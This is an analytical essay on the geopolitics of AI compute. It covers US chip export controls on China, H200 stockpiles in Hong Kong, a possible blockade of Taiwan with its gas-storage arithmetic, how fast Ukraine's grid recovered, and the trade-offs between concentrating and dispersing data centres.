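Defending a large data center may be worthwhile even when each interceptor costs far more than the drone it destroys. A Patriot missile costs over a hundred times as much as a Shahed drone, but 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE cost about $6 billion, the price of 1,500 Patriots. The UAE can afford to defend such a site, but it may not be able to get the missiles because the war used up so many.

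In April, Epoch AI predicted that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not stop the growth of computing worldwide, though it could slow data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The rise in the American share of new compute is consistent with that prediction. The United States may gain if investors prefer sites outside the range of Iranian drones, although its grid would then have to power those sites.

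### Chip controls at the end of 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has loosened some of these rules and tightened others. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

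A statement in July 2026 still described H200 exports to China as "minimal". *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by late November. Beijing had let some in, and several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

So at least for this chip, the Chinese government was holding back supply as well as the American one. How much it was giving up depends on what Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, can produce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia accounts for just over 60 per cent of the world total, and growth of 3.3 times adds 2.3 times the existing stock in a year. Huawei's output for the year is then at most roughly

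17.1 million × 2.3 × 0.6 × 0.04 ≈ 0.9 million H100-equivalents.

The chips in Hong Kong equal nearly eight months of that. Beijing probably wants to keep customers for Huawei, and it has reason to avoid relying on chips that Washington could stop selling again. It may also be using the delay to bargain. In any case, a government that expected AI to decide everything within a year or two would be unlikely to leave so many chips in a warehouse.

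On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented compute abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Existing providers must obtain a licence within ninety days or face further export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, unless the buyer is American. For now it does not cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies could still rent compute there.

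ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute is a fifth of China's total and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April it put the share of the total at more than a third, so the estimate is not very stable. In its headline, ChinaTalk puts the rule's effect at six months of lead, which is plausible. If China lost a third of its best compute and the rest doubled every year, it would need seven months to recover the loss, or four months if the rest grew 3.3 times a year.

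The gain depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will use the rule fully, because a week later Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang. Huang had stepped down during a scandal over chip diversion and espionage that remains unresolved. Smugglers have also evaded earlier rules. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*) considers smuggling a likely explanation for the gap, though trade statistics can disagree for other reasons.

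Critics say the controls speed up substitution, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can then spend the money on better chips. Something like this is happening, but it has not yet closed the gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's output, though still growing, could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

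The rising American share doesn't prove that the controls work, since American companies were also spending far more on chips than anyone else. The 1 per cent forecast depends on China remaining short of advanced memory, and it would be badly wrong if Chinese factories learned to make enough or smugglers supplied it. The evidence supports the view that controls have preserved a lead for several years. There is little evidence that they could preserve it for decades, which would give a protected Chinese industry time to mature.

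China can also withhold supplies. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which electronics and weapons makers need, and then suspended most of the controls under a truce with Washington.

### What a blockade of Taiwan would stop

American control of AI chips depends on Taiwan, which the United States does not govern. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, and most of its advanced factories are on the island. A modern chip spends around three months in production at such a factory. A power cut can ruin partly finished chips, so an outage of a few days may reduce deliveries for much longer.

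Taiwan imports about 95 per cent of its energy. It closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and now gets nearly half its electricity from liquefied natural gas, which arrives by ship. The gas must be kept very cold, so it is hard to store, and the tanks hold only about 11 days' normal use. Coal stocks usually last more than a month. Around 30 per cent of the gas came from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz in 2024, so a war in the Gulf can threaten Taiwan's electricity without any Chinese naval action.

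How long the gas would last under a blockade depends on how much Taiwan saves and how many tankers get through. If S is the number of days that storage lasts at normal use, u the share of normal use that continues and a the share of normal deliveries that arrive, the tanks are empty after

S / (u − a) days.

| Gas use, compared with normal | Deliveries that get through | Days until storage is empty |
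|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | None | 11 |
| 50 per cent | None | 22 |
| 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 22 |
| 60 per cent | 40 per cent | 55 |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | No limit |

A leaky blockade and strict rationing together would thus give Taiwan much more time than either would alone. Even empty fuel tanks might not stop the chip factories. TSMC uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and the remaining power stations could produce about five times what TSMC uses while the coal lasted. But to keep the factories running, the government would have to cut off homes and other industries, which any elected government would find hard to sustain.

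A complete blockade would cut off the chip supply more directly than one aimed only at fuel, because the factories need imported chemicals and spare parts, and finished chips have to leave by air or sea. A fuel blockade would take weeks to have its full effect, leaving time for negotiation or for other countries to escort tankers.

China would not clearly gain from a shock to chip supplies. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to one as the American economy. But a Chinese government worried about falling permanently behind in AI might accept heavy economic losses to stop the leader from growing. Chips already in the United States would keep running. At the growth rate and national shares given above, the United States will have roughly 41 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and China about 6 million.

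If American supply stopped completely after that and Huawei kept making 0.9 million a year, China would need almost 40 years to catch up. If Huawei instead doubled its output every year, starting in 2027, China would need four to five years. Both cases leave out the wear on old chips, and American supply would not stop completely, because TSMC also has a factory in Arizona. Huawei might well lose its own foreign supplies too. Still, by this calculation, a blockade would threaten the American lead only if it lasted for years or China could expand production very fast in the meantime.

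More factories outside Taiwan would reduce the danger to the United States. They would also give China less reason to fear the economic effects a blockade would have on other countries, and Americans less reason to defend the island. Taiwan's government therefore has an interest in keeping the most advanced factories at home.

### How fast Ukraine restores its electricity

Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's electricity system since 2022, and the resulting outages are the best recent evidence of how long a modern country stays without power. Their length varies greatly depending on what was damaged.

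| Damage | Example | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that control the grid | Cyberattack in December 2015; about 225,000 customers lost power | Within about six hours |
| High-voltage grid | Missile attack on 23 November 2022; most of the country lost power | About half of demand met within a day, about 80 per cent after four days |
| Power stations | Attacks in spring 2024; about 9 gigawatts of capacity lost | Months for damaged units, years for those that have to be rebuilt |

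Engineers can often send electricity around a damaged part of the grid, and they can restart a power station that has only disconnected, so most of Ukraine had some electricity again within days in November 2022. Shortages and planned power cuts lasted through much of the winter, but by April 2023 Ukraine was exporting electricity again. Destroyed generators and large transformers take longer to replace. Manufacturers build the transformers to order, usually over a year or more, and in the summer of 2024 many Ukrainians had no power for hours every day.

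Ukraine had advantages that other countries might lack. It inherited a grid built for heavy Soviet industry, with far more capacity than the country needed by 2022. It can also import electricity from the European Union, whose members sent used equipment. Taiwan's and Guam's grids are not connected to any neighbour's. A data centre in a district with no spare capacity would be near the back of the queue for repairs, behind hospitals and water pumps, unless the government decided the war effort needed it more.

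Ukraine has responded by adding many small gas generators, and in 2025 its largest private power company opened a 200-megawatt battery system spread over six sites. Small units cost more per megawatt, but an attacker has to find and hit many more of them. The drone war continued through the blackouts because drones run on batteries that soldiers can charge from generators.

AWS recovered more slowly in Bahrain than Ukraine's high-voltage grid did in 2022. A grid has many routes, so power can flow around a damaged line until it is repaired, whereas a ruined data centre needs a new building, new chips and a new power connection. AWS told its Bahraini customers to expect no news until early 2027.

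### Concentration and dispersal

A country that loses part of its compute can replace it if it can still buy chips. If a fraction f is destroyed and the remainder grows 3.3 times a year, the country is back where it started after

12 × ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln(3.3) months.

Losing 30 per cent of American compute would set the United States back about four months. Losing half in one successful attack would set it back about seven months, roughly as long as its present lead in models. Such an attack would not end the lead for good unless the attacks continued or the supply of chips also stopped.

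Spreading computing capacity across many sites limits how much an attack can destroy. An attacker able to destroy three sites could eliminate all of a 5-gigawatt campus, but only 12 per cent of the same capacity divided equally among 25 sites. But the 25 sites are harder to defend. A state with ten air-defence batteries can put them all around a single campus, whereas with 25 sites at least 15 would have none. More sites also mean more staff, more deliveries and more places from which a spy could steal a model.

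Concentration also makes export controls easier to enforce. Officials can track a few very large sites, and the November rule is designed for such sites. If its limit applies to each data centre separately, Chinese companies would need nearly 1,600 small ones to replace the 1.2 million H100-equivalents they now rent. Training one model across that many sites is impractical with current methods. Better distributed training methods would protect the leader's computing from attack, but they would also let a rival assemble a large amount of compute from sites too small to notice.

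Edge computing is the most dispersed form of computing. An attack on a data centre would not stop a thousand drones that carry their own models. But export rules have not kept Nvidia's small Jetson processors out of Russian drones, so the AI that is hardest to destroy in a war is also the easiest for an enemy to obtain. Rivals struggle to match frontier models, but these need big data centres, which an enemy can find and attack.
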